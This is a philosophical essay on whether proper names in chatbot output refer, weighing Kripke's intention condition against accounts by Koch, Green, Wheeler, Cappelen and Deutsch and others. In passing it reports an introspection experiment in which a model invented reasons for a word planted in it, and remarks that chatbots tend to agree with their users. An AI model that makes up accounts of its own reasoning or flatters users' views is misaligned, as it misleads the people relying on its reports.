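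Butlin's distinction between a chatbot and its underlying model is hard to derive from the causal chain alone. Most of what the chatbot can do with the name "Peano" comes from the underlying model's training text, so the name has nearly the same history in both systems. If only the chatbot refers, the difference must come from what it uses the word to do. This puts Butlin closer to Putnam, who requires exit rules, than to Mandelkern and Linzen, who require nothing of the kind. But he is more lenient than Putnam because he lets a system meet the requirement through text, such as a typed message that gets someone a table at a restaurant.

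Machines now resemble the one Putnam described in 1981 less than they did even in 2021. Many current systems take in images and sound, search the web, operate software and in some cases control robots, so they have entry and exit rules of a sort. A text-only model is now a test case for theories of reference, useful because it has nothing but words to work with. Putnam's argument from isolation does not cover a system that can recognise an apple in a photograph and order a bag of them. But such a system still has no more contact with Peano than Luke does, and if its "Peano" refers to him, it must have got the name through other people's words.

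## What a speaker must intend to borrow a name

The main obstacle to applying Kripke's theory to machines is the intention condition, which requires anyone who learns a name to intend to use it as the person they learned it from did. A chatbot's use of "Peano" has a history that leads back to Peano, much as Luke's does, but if the chatbot cannot intend anything, the chain may break just before it reaches the chatbot.

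In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag argues that Mandelkern and Linzen leave out part of Kripke's account. He uses the term *naive externalism* for the view that a word's history settles its reference by itself. Kripke occasionally spoke of a causal or historical connection between a name's present use and the baptism, but when he described how a name passes from one speaker to the next, he wrote about what the receiver intends. On Ostertag's reading, two facts explain why his own use of "Nixon" refers to Nixon: the person who taught him the name used it for Nixon, and he intends his use to refer to the same man. Naive externalism includes only the first. Koch quotes a similar complaint from Fintan Mallory, who says that whatever connects a bot's output to its training data, the machine does not make the connection by intentionally repeating anything.

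Ostertag allows that Mandelkern and Linzen never explicitly endorse naive externalism, and they discuss intentions separately. He sees no barrier in principle to models' words referring if models can have the right intentions, or if reference does not depend on deferring to other people's usage, but he has doubts about both. How serious the obstacle is depends on what the intention condition requires, and Kripke's one sentence leaves much of that open.

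### When the speaker needs the intention, and how strong it must be

Ostertag's second fact concerns what he intends as he says "Nixon", whereas Kripke's sentence concerns what a speaker intends "when he learns" the name. Koch separates this question of timing from the question of what the speaker must intend, and he finds three things the condition could require.

On the strictest reading, the speaker must have a particular individual in mind and intend to use the name for that individual, who must be the one others use it for. Philosophers call this a *de re* intention. On a weaker reading, she needs only a *de dicto* intention, which is an intention to refer to whoever the others refer to, even if she does not know who that is. On the most lenient reading, it is enough that she does not intend to depart from their use.

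The table shows what each of these readings implies about three people. The man who names his aardvark "Napoleon" should not count as borrowing the name. A small child and an adult who says a familiar name without thinking about it should both count as borrowing the names they use.

| What the condition demands | The aardvark's owner | An adult speaking automatically | A small child |
|---|---|---|---|
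| An intention about a known individual | Fails | Fails, if every use needs the intention | Passes with "Grandma", fails with people she knows only by name |
| An intention to refer to whoever others refer to | Fails | Fails, if every use needs the intention | Fails, if the intention must be a conscious thought |
| No intention to depart from others' use | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The lenient reading gets all three cases right, but it counts too many cases as borrowing a name. A parrot that has picked up "Napoleon" from its owner does not intend to depart from anybody's use, yet few people would say that the parrot refers to the emperor.

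Koch sets different requirements for learning a name and for using it later. He rejects the *de re* reading in both cases, because it would bring back the requirement, which Kripke removed, that a speaker know whom she is naming. For later uses he also rejects the *de dicto* reading. Someone who mentions Obama may intend to tell you something about him, but she rarely has any intention about how her use of the name relates to other people's. So once a speaker has learned a name, it keeps its reference when she uses it, as long as she doesn't intend otherwise.

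Koch thinks that learning a name, and so joining a chain of communication, takes more than starting to produce a name that others have produced. The speaker must also secure continuity between others' earlier uses and her own later ones. For a human being, the *de dicto* intention is a plausible way to do this, but Koch allows for other ways and claims that a model's design is one of them.

The phrase "contrary intention" is ambiguous. The onlooker who mistakes Smith for Jones in Kripke's leaf-raking example does, in a sense, intend to use "Jones" for somebody other than its bearer, yet the name still refers to Jones. So the intention a speaker must lack is presumably one like the aardvark owner's, to give the name a new use. Koch notes the ambiguity but sets it aside, because a model without intentions has neither kind.

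### Changing one's mind later

Kipper and Soysal, in *A Kripkean Argument for Descriptivism*, object to requiring the intention only at the moment of learning. They borrow a case from Tyler Burge, in which a patient tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, because his word means what it means for doctors, and arthritis affects only joints. Suppose he intended to follow the doctors' usage when he first heard the word, but later decides to use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments that includes inflamed muscles. Kipper and Soysal think he can clearly do this. If only his original intention counted, he could not, and people could control what their words mean only when they first learn them.

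A variation on Kripke's aardvark example raises the same problem. A man might learn the name "Napoleon" at school, intending to use it for the emperor, and twenty years later give the name to his pet aardvark. He met the condition when he learned the name, so a rule based only on his intention at that time would imply that he refers to the emperor whenever he calls the aardvark.

Koch replies that the objection does not count against Michael Devitt's view, which Kipper and Soysal are criticising. Koch and Devitt both accept that a later decision to use a word differently changes its reference. But it does not follow that a speaker who makes no such decision must keep renewing her original intention. This reply seems right, and it also deals with the case of the late aardvark.

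Devitt's own account fits the reply. In *Deference and the Use Theory* (ProtoSociology, *Modernization in Times of Globalization II*, 2011), he says that borrowing is an intentional act which the borrower performs when she hears the name. Her later uses must come from the ability she gained then, and that ability must have the right causal history, but she need not know who lent her the name or even that she borrowed it. Devitt avoids the word "deference" because it suggests that a speaker looks back to her source every time she uses the name. He complains that John Searle read such a backward-looking intention into Kripke's sentence. Kipper and Soysal answer that Kripke elsewhere mentions intentions to preserve reference without tying them to the time of learning, so his text will probably not settle the dispute.

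### The risk of turning back into descriptivism

The timing dispute is part of Kipper and Soysal's larger argument that if Kripke applies the intention condition to every use of a name, his theory becomes a form of the descriptivism it was meant to replace.

Kipper and Soysal start from Kripke's concession that a speaker's intention can settle what a name refers to. If she resolves to use "Gödel" for whoever proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and sticks to it, then her "Gödel" refers to Schmidt in the story of the stolen proof. Kripke thought that people seldom do this. Kipper and Soysal then generalise the intention condition, arguing that a causal chain can give a speaker's name its reference only if she intends to refer to whoever stands at the start of that chain. If she does, she associates a description with the name, something like "the person at the start of the chain that led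 to my use of it". By Kripke's concession, that intention settles the reference, so every successful use of a name depends on a description.

They admit that an opponent has a promising reply, which is close to Koch's position on later uses. History could fix reference by default, and intentions would matter only when they conflict with it. A speaker with no view on the matter would then refer without associating any such description with the name.

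Kipper and Soysal reply that no speaker is really neutral. They define an intention to refer as a disposition to adjust one's beliefs. Suppose Ella becomes almost certain that the person at the start of the chain behind her "Gödel" won the Einstein Award in 1951. She still gives only a 10% chance to "Gödel won the Einstein Award", and says that the news about the chain has no bearing on it. Kipper and Soysal conclude that this chain cannot give her "Gödel" its reference. A speaker who adjusts her beliefs to news of this kind has the intention, and one who doesn't has dispositions that conflict with the chain's being relevant.

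The definition makes the intention very easy to have. A three-year-old who knows of Napoleon only from a picture book could not understand a report about the start of a causal chain. Kipper and Soysal would presumably say that she believes what her parents tell her about "Napoleon", and that this shows an implicit intention to use the name as they do. They also say that speakers need not be able to state the descriptions they associate with a word. But if believing what one hears is enough, then almost anyone who learns a name in the ordinary way has the intention, and the resulting descriptivism is much milder than the view Kripke attacked.

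The argument gives Kripke's defenders a reason to keep the intention condition weak, whatever they think about machines. The more a speaker must intend to borrow a name, the more the intention looks like a description that fixes the reference by itself. A weak condition is also easier for a machine to meet.

### Intentions nobody notices

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, thinks Koch has overlooked implicit intentions. Koch describes the positive intention as "explicit" and finds it too demanding for everyday speech. But most intentions are implicit. People walk, eat and talk intentionally without attending to what they intend. Green therefore proposes that a speaker must intend to use the name as the person she got it from did, though she need not think about doing so. An adult speaking automatically can meet this condition at every use, and perhaps a child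 can too.

Green argues against relying on the mere absence of a contrary intention by considering what a speaker would say if asked about her intentions. A woman who has mentioned Obama several times would normally agree that she meant to refer to a particular person. If she said that she had no intention of referring to anyone, we would be less confident that she had been talking about Obama, even though she had no contrary intention.

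This supports Green's option less than he suggests. The woman's odd reply would make a listener wonder whether she had been reciting something or testing a microphone. She was also asked whom she meant, which is a question about speaker's reference. She could have meant a particular person without intending anything about how others use his name. Green does acknowledge that Koch requires continuity with earlier use as well as an absence.

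The two positions are closer on how people learn names. Devitt calls borrowing intentional, but he denies that the borrower must think about reference or deference. In his view, she starts a particular kind of mental process, largely unaware of its nature and perhaps not conscious of starting it. Raatikainen, in *Theories of Reference*, mostly follows Devitt but adds that the borrower must be linguistically sophisticated enough to understand that she is hearing a proper name, a requirement that rocks and worms do not meet. In a footnote, he tentatively goes further than Devitt, suggesting that even when someone first learns a name, it may be enough that she roughly understands how names work and does not decide to use this one in a new way.

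Raatikainen's suggestion rules out the parrot, which has no idea what a name is. It would also require a defender of machine reference to show that the model understands proper names, instead of showing that it has an intention. A sceptic may be just as unwilling to grant that understanding.

Green does not make machine reference depend on any of this. He points out that he could utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that its first word is a noun and its second a verb, and "mbwa" would still refer to dogs. He argues that language models are also sensitive to grammar, so the words they produce are real words with their usual meanings. The example is persuasive for Green, who is repeating another language on purpose. It is harder to say whether sensitivity to grammar would be enough without that purpose.

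### Reference without deference

Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference Without Deference* (2024), deny that a speaker must intend to defer to others in order to borrow a name. They defend *pure externalism*, the view that people share reference through causal and historical connections, without having to defer to anyone. Kripke had shown that speakers can all refer to Gödel without sharing any beliefs about him. Cappelen and Deutsch think speakers do not need to share an intention to defer either.

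Cappelen and Deutsch offer two counterexamples modelled on Kripke's. The first is an imaginary linguist called N. Chomsky, whose views are cruder than the real Chomsky's. He thinks that reference is an incoherent idea and that there are no languages or linguistic communities, so when he learns a word, he never intends to use it with the same reference as anyone else. The second is Alfred the Anarchist, whose neighbours have a new baby called Alpha. Alfred has read *Naming and Necessity*, defers to nothing, and has trained himself not to form the intention Kripke describes when he hears a new name. He still says "I wish Alpha wouldn't scream so much", and Cappelen and Deutsch take him to be talking about Alpha.

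They also doubt that speakers must defer to experts in order to refer. On their reading, Putnam says only that people rely on experts to find out whether something is gold. "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" never uses the word "deference", though readers often credit Putnam with the view that ordinary speakers refer to gold by deferring to people who can identify it. Cappelen was once on a flight with all the world's experts on quotation. If the plane had crashed, they remark, everyone else could still have used "quotation" to refer to quotation.

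Kripke introduced his condition to explain how "Napoleon" can come to name an aardvark. Cappelen and Deutsch reply that a decision to rename something may well change a name's reference, but that this doesn't support the further claim that everyone else needs a positive intention to conform. Their reasoning is sound. Koch makes the same point about later uses of a name, and Cappelen and Deutsch extend it to the moment when a speaker learns the name.

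Cappelen and Deutsch's counterexamples are less convincing. A philosopher who denies that intentions exist still has them, and N. Chomsky may intend to use names as others do, whatever theory he holds. Cappelen and Deutsch anticipate the objection that people show deference in how they act, not in what they profess. They answer that Alfred will refuse to behave in whatever way the objector specifies, but his refusal makes it less clear that he refers to Alpha. Suppose the neighbours tell Alfred that Alpha is the quiet twin and that her sister does the screaming, but he ignores them and keeps calling the screamer "Alpha". One could say that he now has his own name for the sister, or that he is still talking about Alpha and is mistaken about her.

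Which of these is right depends partly on whether the question is about a speaker's *idiolect*, his personal version of the language, or about a shared language. Kipper and Soysal say explicitly that they are discussing idiolects, and in his own idiolect Alfred can presumably use "Alpha" for whomever he likes. Cappelen and Deutsch discuss meaning in a shared language, where they say a man cannot make "dog" mean cat by wanting it to. Questions about the semantic reference of a chatbot's words are closer to the second subject. This helps the case for machines, since what a word stands for in English does not depend on each user's intentions.

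However, a lack of contrary intentions is not enough to make a string of letters a use of an English name. The ants at the picnic also left English-looking marks and had no contrary intentions. Cappelen and Deutsch say that causal connections among speakers make the difference, and they think it is a mistake to expect a list of necessary and sufficient conditions. They remove the intention condition but don't say which causal connections would be good enough for a machine.

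### Whether a model could have the thinnest intention

Ostertag's other possibility was that models do have the right intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish thick and thin versions of the intention requirement. On the thick version, a speaker refers to something only if she intends to refer to whatever fits her main beliefs about it. Luke's case counts against this, because he intends "Peano" to refer to whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but his use of the name still refers to Peano.

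On the thin version, the speaker intends the word to refer to whatever its history in her community has made it refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen require only that she implicitly represent herself as a member of a speech community and implicitly intend to follow its usage, since hardly anyone would qualify if she had to think about her community consciously. Luke meets this condition and ants do not, but they call language models a much harder case. A sceptic could hold that intending anything requires consciousness, goals of one's own, or an ability to represent oneself and other minds, and that models lack one or more of these.

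They leave the question open, but warn against holding models to a higher standard than children, who refer successfully without any clear idea of a speech community. The warning rightly rules out requiring a model to be able to explain what it is doing. But showing that the required intention is simple does not show that a model has it. We have independent reason to think that a two-year-old who says "Grandma" has intentions of some kind, because she wants things, looks where her parents look, and tries to get people to respond.

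Koch assumes that current models have no mental states, at least not in the sense in which people have them, and cites broad agreement on this. The assumption is partly strategic, because if a model's words can refer even though it has no mind, they can certainly refer if it turns out to have one.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the opposite view in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from everyday observations, such as that chatbots answer questions and make suggestions, and take them literally. They argue that answering a question requires knowledge, knowledge requires belief, and action requires intention. They conclude that advanced models have knowledge, beliefs and intentions, but set aside consciousness. Someone who agrees with Koch will resist the first step and say that a chatbot only produces what would be an answer if a person gave it. Cappelen, who also wrote the paper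 with Deutsch, accepts both possibilities that Ostertag doubts.

Researchers have also looked for something like intentions inside the models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They found that before the model wrote any of the second line, its internal activity already represented the word "rabbit", which then ended the line. When they suppressed that activity, the line ended in "habit" instead. So the model had something that resembles a plan, in that an internal state represented a later word and helped to produce it.

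A second experiment comes close to Green's idea of asking the speaker. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted an unrelated word into a model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said it had not. When he also planted a representation of the word in the model's earlier internal activity, the model more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. Its reply therefore depended partly on its earlier internal states, not only on the text in front of it. But because the model made up reasons, there is cause to be wary of what models report about themselves.

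Both results concern which word a model will produce or has produced, so they aren't direct evidence about whether it intends to use "Peano" for the person others call by that name. A model could plan every rhyme in a poem without representing a speech community.

Kipper and Soysal write only about people, but their definition suggests a more direct test. By that definition, a speaker intends "Gödel" to refer to the person her community calls "Gödel" if she adjusts her beliefs about Gödel to whatever she learns about that person. Chatbots often behave similarly. If a chatbot is given a convincing document which states that the mathematician other people call "Peano" spent a year in Lisbon, it will usually go on to say that Peano once lived in Lisbon. If the intention is only a disposition of this sort, present chatbots come close to having it. But Kipper and Soysal define the disposition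 in terms of degrees of belief, and anyone who shares Koch's assumption will say that a chatbot changes its sentences without believing any of them.

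## Whether training can replace the intention

Koch grants that present language models intend nothing, and argues that the names they produce refer all the same. In his view, training does for a model what Kripke's intention does for a person. His argument has four steps:

1. Kripke requires a person who learns a name to intend to use it as others do, because something has to secure continuity between their past uses and her future ones.
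2. Anything else that secures this continuity will do as well.
3. Training secures it, because developers build a model to pick up words and then apply them as the writers of its training text did.
4. So the names in the model's output refer to whatever they refer to in the training text.

Koch thinks most of the borrowing happens in pretraining, but he also allows that a chatbot might pick up a name from a user's message. In that case the model has had no training on that name. It can only rely on a general habit, acquired earlier, of continuing other people's usage.

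### From a purpose to a substitute

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Koch says that Kripke was quite explicit about the purpose of the intention condition, but in the passage Koch quotes, Kripke only states the condition and gives the aardvark called Napoleon as a case that fails it. Koch infers from this example that Kripke wanted to exclude speakers who knowingly depart from standard usage. One can exclude them either by requiring the right intention or by building a system that never departs from standard usage.

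Some requirements have a purpose but allow no substitute. The law requires a signature on a will so that the estate goes where the dead person wanted. A secret recording might prove her wishes beyond doubt, but in most places it would not be a valid will. Other requirements allow substitutes that serve the same purpose. A club may tell its hikers to carry a map so that they don't get lost, and a satellite receiver would serve that purpose too. Koch needs Kripke's condition to be of this second kind, so that training can replace the intention.

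Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, treat the intention as necessary. On their reading of Kripke, a speaker defers to others' use of a name only if she intends to. Without that intention, her word gets either a new reference, as when someone names a pet aardvark "Napoleon", or none at all. A system that never gives old names to new bearers avoids the first outcome, but its names might still have no reference, like "Napoleon" said by a parrot.

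If "continuity" means that a name keeps its reference, the third step assumes that the model's names refer, which is what Koch set out to show. If it means only that the model puts "Peano" in the same kinds of sentences as people do, a random letter generator could achieve it by luck, and Koch himself says that such a generator doesn't produce English sentences.

A better reading is that the model uses "Peano" as it does because people used the name that way, and would have used it differently if people had. We can check this without first deciding whether the model refers. The letter generator fails the test because its output does not depend on what anyone has said about Peano. The aardvark's owner also fails, because what he says using "Napoleon" depends on his pet and not on what people say about the emperor. The parrot passes only in part, because it got the sound from its owner but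 its use of the sound has little to do with how she uses the name.

On this reading, Koch has a good reason to say that a model borrows its names, but he has not shown that such borrowing is enough for reference. Someone who believes that only an agent can use a name will not accept that it is. But that person needs an argument for the belief, since the aardvark example doesn't provide one.

### The same practice by a different mechanism

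Green objects to Koch's claim that developers build models to apply words "in just the same way" as the writers of the training text. People do not appear to learn words by building vectors from statistics about text, and Green says Koch would need a psychological theory on which they do. Models also do different things with words than people do. A writer may have been looking at a beach ball when she called it red, and other writers were apologising or giving warnings. Green doubts a model can do any of this.

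In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that he never claimed people and models process language alike. Developers design a model to mimic human usage as closely as possible, and it can do so by very different means. He also points out that the causal theory never required speakers to recognise the things they name. A person who could not apologise or warn anyone could still refer to people by name.

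These replies seem right, but they show that "just the same way" was too strong. Models make claims about Peano that nobody in the training text made, and some of those claims are false. Green wonders whether "largely the same way" would be enough for the argument, though he doubts the question is worth pursuing. Koch needs only that models use the name for the same person as the training text does. False claims don't prevent this, just as Luke's false belief about Peano didn't stop him from referring to Peano.

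Koch also explains why people would need an intention when models do not. People are free agents, so they can choose whether to continue a practice of using a name or start a new one. A model has no such choice and continues the practices in its training data.

Chatbots are more flexible than this suggests. If a user writes that her aardvark is called Napoleon, a chatbot will usually use the name for the aardvark for the rest of the conversation. Koch's earlier statement that models are built so that departures from standard usage "cannot occur" is therefore an exaggeration. Still, the chatbot has adopted the user's new practice, as her friends would, rather than starting one of its own. This fits Koch's general picture of a system that continues whatever usage it encounters.

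### Wheeler's objection that training only counts words

Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, agrees with Koch that names in chatbot output can refer, but denies that a model joins a chain of communication. Training, he says, uses people's posts only as data about which words tend to follow which. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in a philosophy book, which an investigator can do for Kant or A. J. Ayer without caring what either was saying. He thinks it likewise makes no difference to training that people who wrote about Peano were referring to Peano.

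But someone who counts occurrences of "and" gets a number, while a trained model produces the words themselves in new sentences. The count also ignores nearly everything about the books, whereas a model that predicts text well has to learn that "Peano" goes with axioms and not with baking. Wheeler accepts something close to this, since he says the trained model has implicitly internalised a semantics and a conception of the world.

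Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a similar point about the network inside a model, which works only on numbers. Researchers have trained networks of this type on protein data and brain scans as well as on text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the network cannot know whether its numbers encode language, a user's browser history or the brain activity of a fish. If the network intends anything, they add, it intends to predict the missing token.

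This is a good reason to doubt that models intend to follow English usage, but Koch already assumes that they don't. The numbers came from English text, and the system turns its results back into English text. A telegraph also turns "Peano" into electrical pulses and back, and the name still refers to Peano. The comparison is imperfect, because a person chose the words of the telegram, but it shows that a chain of reference can continue through a stage at which a name is only a signal.

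### Design and proper function

Wheeler's own explanation begins with automatic messages from his bank. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account, where they receive messages addressed to "SAMUEL". Each message is for one of them in particular, although nobody at the bank had either man in mind. Wheeler once filled in a form, and the bank's computer has handled the messages since. He thinks the name refers because the bank and its customers share a general purpose. Similarly, a thermostat that shows 70.3°F displays a truth because people designed it to show the temperature.

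He connects these examples with the philosopher Ruth Millikan's notion of *proper function*. A thing's proper function is what it is supposed to do, given the history that explains why it exists. Hearts are supposed to pump blood because pumping blood is how earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has this function. On Wheeler's account of Millikan, proper function explains how words can have the function of referring even though no one designed language. Models do have designers, who in his view built them to give true and relevant answers. When the designers succeed, a model uses words as it is supposed to, and the words refer.

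Stone and Stojnić doubt that designers' intentions can fix what a chatbot's sentences mean. In older programs that turn weather data into written forecasts, engineers decided how the words would express the data. Nobody makes such decisions for a chatbot. When ChatGPT wrote "those pieces" in a conversation about a user's essays, no designer had chosen that phrase to refer to the essays. One can extend the point to names. The bank's record links "Samuel" to one customer, but the designers of a chatbot that uses the name "Peano" may never have heard of him.

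Wheeler could answer that the designers had a general intention to build something that gives true answers about whatever users ask. But that intention does not make "Peano" refer to Peano rather than Gödel. Only people's use of the name can do that, and the model gets that use from its training text. Wheeler himself says that meaning in a model's output depends on people having written the training text intentionally, and that Koch is right to this extent. It would also be odd if reference depended on the designers' interest in truth. A company might build a model only to write fantasy novels, and "Paris" in one of those novels could still refer to the city.

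Wheeler adapts a story by the philosopher Donald Davidson to show that a model's origin matters. In the story, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact duplicate of Davidson. Davidson argues that the duplicate would mean nothing by its words. Wheeler imagines an accidental duplicate of a language model, which would give the same answers as the original although nobody designed or trained it. He concludes that it would not be providing truths.

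Koch's account gives the same result, so the case does not favour Wheeler. The duplicate lacks both designers and human text, so it helps to consider cases that lack only one. Suppose an engineer testing hardware leaves a faulty program running, and it happens to train a network on a copy of the web, though nobody meant to build a chatbot. If the network answers questions about Peano as well as any other model, it is hard to believe that its "Peano" lacks a bearer just because no designer had a purpose for the network. Now suppose that designers with excellent intentions train a model on the output of a random letter generator, which by sheer chance looks like English. Their intentions do not connect the model's "Peano" with Peano.

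Training on people's words therefore seems to matter more than what the designers wanted, and Koch's term "design" is best read as what training does. One can adapt proper function in the same way, since training keeps the settings that match human usage, somewhat as natural selection keeps hearts that pump. Wheeler makes a similar comparison in a note. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, warn that an inherited causal link may not be enough if the model has not also acquired functions that involve the world. Whether it has acquired them is a question about its internal states.

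### ChatGPT's answers about itself

Part of Wheeler's case against Koch rests on answers from ChatGPT. Wheeler writes that ChatGPT is "quite explicit" that it does not work as Koch describes, and he cites two exchanges in an appendix. Neither contains such a denial. One is a standard account of tokens and prediction. The other adds that a model can predict text well only if it represents who people such as Einstein and Mozart are, which, if anything, supports Koch. Koch could also have cited two further answers in the appendix, according to which a model's words inherit their reference from human sources and training preserves the causal continuity that secures reference for people.

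None of these answers is strong evidence. When Wheeler asked why he should trust them, ChatGPT replied that they reproduced public documents and did not come from introspection. Such documents can show that pretraining consists in predicting tokens, which nobody in this debate disputes, but not whether a name still refers to its bearer after passing through that process. Wheeler also put some of his own views into the questions, and chatbots tend to agree with their users. Readers can judge his argument about counting "and" without the transcripts.

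### Green's alternative: phatic acts

Green thinks the dispute about continuity is avoidable. He draws on J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words*, which distinguishes several things a speaker does in saying something. As Green explains it, a speaker performs a *phatic act* when she produces words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar, even if she doesn't know what they mean. If she does know, she also performs a *locutionary act*, and if she commits herself to what she says, as in a claim or a promise, she performs an *illocutionary act* as well. An actor on stage usually doesn't make that commitment.

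Green performs a phatic act when he utters the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka". He could show his grasp of the grammar by agreeing that another Swahili verb would also fit after "mbwa". Someone could then report his exact words, and what he said might be true even though he did not understand it. Green takes this as a sign that the words kept their meaning. If dust settled in the shape of the same letters, it would not form words, because grammar played no part in where it fell.

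Since language models are sensitive to grammar too, Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that the names they produce refer. This account also covers words like "not" and "every", which nobody introduced by baptising anything, and it does not require models to learn or use language as people do.

Koch replies that phatic acts need intentions too. Austin spoke of uttering words "as belonging to" a vocabulary, which Koch takes to mean uttering them with the intention that they belong to it. In an example Koch borrows from Indrek Reiland, a competent English speaker coughs and the noise happens to sound like "go", but she has not performed a phatic act. In an example from John Searle, an American soldier captured by Italian troops recites a line of German poetry he does not understand, hoping to pass for a German. Koch says this is a phatic act only because the soldier intends to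 utter a German sentence.

The cough is a weak counterexample. The speaker knows English grammar, but her grammar did not produce the noise, so Green can exclude it for the same reason he excludes the dust. A slip of the tongue counts in his favour. Stone and Stojnić describe a speaker who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" instead. She has said something false about rats, although she never intended to use that word. Koch could reply that she still intended to speak English.

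Koch's reply, however, creates a difficulty for his own position. He argues that, without an intention, a model's output might only accidentally resemble English words. But he also holds that the resemblance is no accident, because training makes the model continue human usage. If training can replace the intention that Kripke required, Koch would have to explain why Green cannot use it to replace the one that Austin required.

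Koch has a better objection. Suppose he makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and uses it in a grammatical sentence, and someone happens to have that name. Koch has not referred to that person. Grammar can make the sound a noun without determining whose name it is. Green could reply that "Buguhajorishka" in Koch's mouth is not the same word as the stranger's name, but he would then need an account of what makes two utterances the same word, and the obvious candidate is their history.

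Stone and Stojnić combine grammar and history in this way. On their account, a speaker produces a particular word when the mechanism behind her speech selects an item that she acquired from earlier uses of that word. The word then has its standard meaning, whatever she intended. They argue that models also acquire such items from training text and select among them, and they compare a chatbot to a chess program. The program's output counts as chess moves because people designed it to conform to the rules, although it does not intend to. The comparison supports Koch's second step by giving an example of a conventional practice in which a mechanism can stand in for an intention. Unlike chess moves, however, names must also have the right history.

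### A developer swaps two names

Suppose a developer swaps the names "Peano" and "Gödel" throughout a model's training text, then trains the model as usual. A user asks who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and the model answers "Peano". This could be a false answer about Peano, or a true answer that calls Gödel by the wrong name.

Koch's argument favours reading the model's answer as a true one about Gödel. The model continues the usage in its training text, where "Peano" appears only where the author was writing about Gödel. If people had said different things about Gödel, the model would say different things using "Peano". Similarly, when a hospital changes patients' names in case reports, a doctor who reads about "Mrs Hill" learns about a real patient with another name. Stone and Stojnić's account supports the same reading. They say that spelling does not settle which word someone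 has produced, so the model's "Peano" may be the name "Gödel" misspelled.

Green's account seems to imply that the answer is false, because the model has produced a grammatical English sentence and "Peano" in English names Peano. On Wheeler's account, the developer's reason for the swap matters. If the swap was a mistake, the designers still meant the system to answer in ordinary English, so the answer is about Peano and is wrong. If the developer wanted a private code, the answer is about Gödel.

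Users would have good reason to call the answer wrong. A student who already knows Peano's name from her lectures and copies the sentence into an exam has written something false about Peano, whatever the developer did to the training text.

The case exposes a gap in Koch's argument that a model's names refer to the same things as ours. He notes that developers could train a system to depart from human usage, but thinks that the aim of perfect prediction guarantees continuity in existing models. In the swapped case, however, the model could predict its training text perfectly and still not use "Peano" as English speakers do. Koch therefore also needs to assume that the training text fairly represents how people use names. This assumption is safe for most of the text that developers use, but where it is false, successful training cannot make up for it.

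### A model that learns from another model

New models learn some names partly from text that older models wrote. In the extreme case, a second model learns only from text that a first model wrote. Its use of "Peano" goes back to the first model, then to the people whose writing trained that model, and eventually to Peano.

If Koch is right that the first model's "Peano" refers to Peano, his argument applies to the second model as well, because its training text contains a name that refers and training passes the reference on. The same is true of a third model or a hundredth. Kripke's theory sets no limit on the length of a chain, and people today refer to Cicero as successfully as his grandchildren's generation did. But if the first model's names do not refer, the second model cannot inherit reference from them.

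Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, support the idea that a mindless process can pass on reference. They call a name's reference *derivative* if it comes through a causal chain from an original inscription. They begin with n-gram models, simple programs that choose each word based on the few words before it. An n-gram model that takes a very long stretch of preceding words into account merely copies passages from its data, and the names in those passages refer as they would in a photocopy. Lederman and Mahowald think that an instance of "Shakespeare" can inherit the poet as its referent even when the program picks single words without regard to context. A photocopy of a photocopy still contains Shakespeare's name, and by the same reasoning so would the output of a second program that copied the first.

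Long machine chains carry a practical risk that invented names will spread undetected. Suppose the first model invents a mathematician called "Lorenzo Vantini" and cites his theorem in thousands of documents. The second model will use this name as confidently as it uses "Peano", but the chain ends at an invention, so the name has no bearer. People can sometimes catch such mistakes by visiting an archive or consulting a mathematician's papers, but models that only read one another's text cannot. The second model's training also gives it no way to tell the two kinds of name apart.

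People can also come after a machine in the chain. Many students presumably now first encounter a minor mathematician's name in a chatbot's answer. If the chatbot had broken the chain, a student who intended to use the name as the chatbot did would be talking about nobody, even if everything she had read was true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who deny that chatbot output means anything, accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from it. They could say that the student refers because she intends to follow the usage of mathematicians in general, not the chatbot's. That is plausible when she knows that mathematicians use the name. But if she has forgotten where she found it and has no view about who else uses it, the most natural explanation of how she still refers to the mathematician is that the name reached her through the machine with its reference intact.

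## Shared names and ambiguous words

Koch concludes that the names in a model's output refer to whatever they refer to in its training text. This doesn't yet settle what "Tom Jones" refers to, because a large collection of English text uses the name for a Welsh singer, the lyricist of *The Fantasticks*, the hero of Henry Fielding's 1749 novel, and many men who never became famous. Each of these uses has its own origin and chain of communication, but they all appear in the training text with the same spelling.

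Human speakers seldom have trouble with shared names. A woman at a concert who says "Tom Jones is late" is drawing on what she has heard about the singer, so she continues the chain of uses that leads back to him, even if she also has a neighbour called Tom Jones. A language model has learned from the chains for all the Tom Joneses in its training text. When it writes "Tom Jones is late", the name refers to a definite person only if something determines which chain the model is continuing. The problem is easy to miss with "Peano", because almost everyone who writes that name means the mathematician.

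### Two names with one spelling

The philosopher David Kaplan, in *Words* (1990), argued against counting words by their spelling. He treats a word as something that one person creates and others pass on, and its spelling and pronunciation may change greatly along the way. "Color" and "colour" are therefore one word, while "base" meaning low and "base" meaning bottom are two. Kaplan counts names in the same way. His parents called him David because they admired David Hume, so a causal chain of sorts runs from Hume's name to his, but he and Hume have different names. They share a *generic name*, which belongs to nobody in particular and which parents draw on when they name a child.

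The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if "Alice" is many names that sound alike, each can have its own convention that determines its bearer. Some philosophers prefer to speak of one name with several "name-using practices", Gareth Evans's term. This change of vocabulary doesn't help with the model, because we would still have to ask which practice it is continuing instead of which name it is using.

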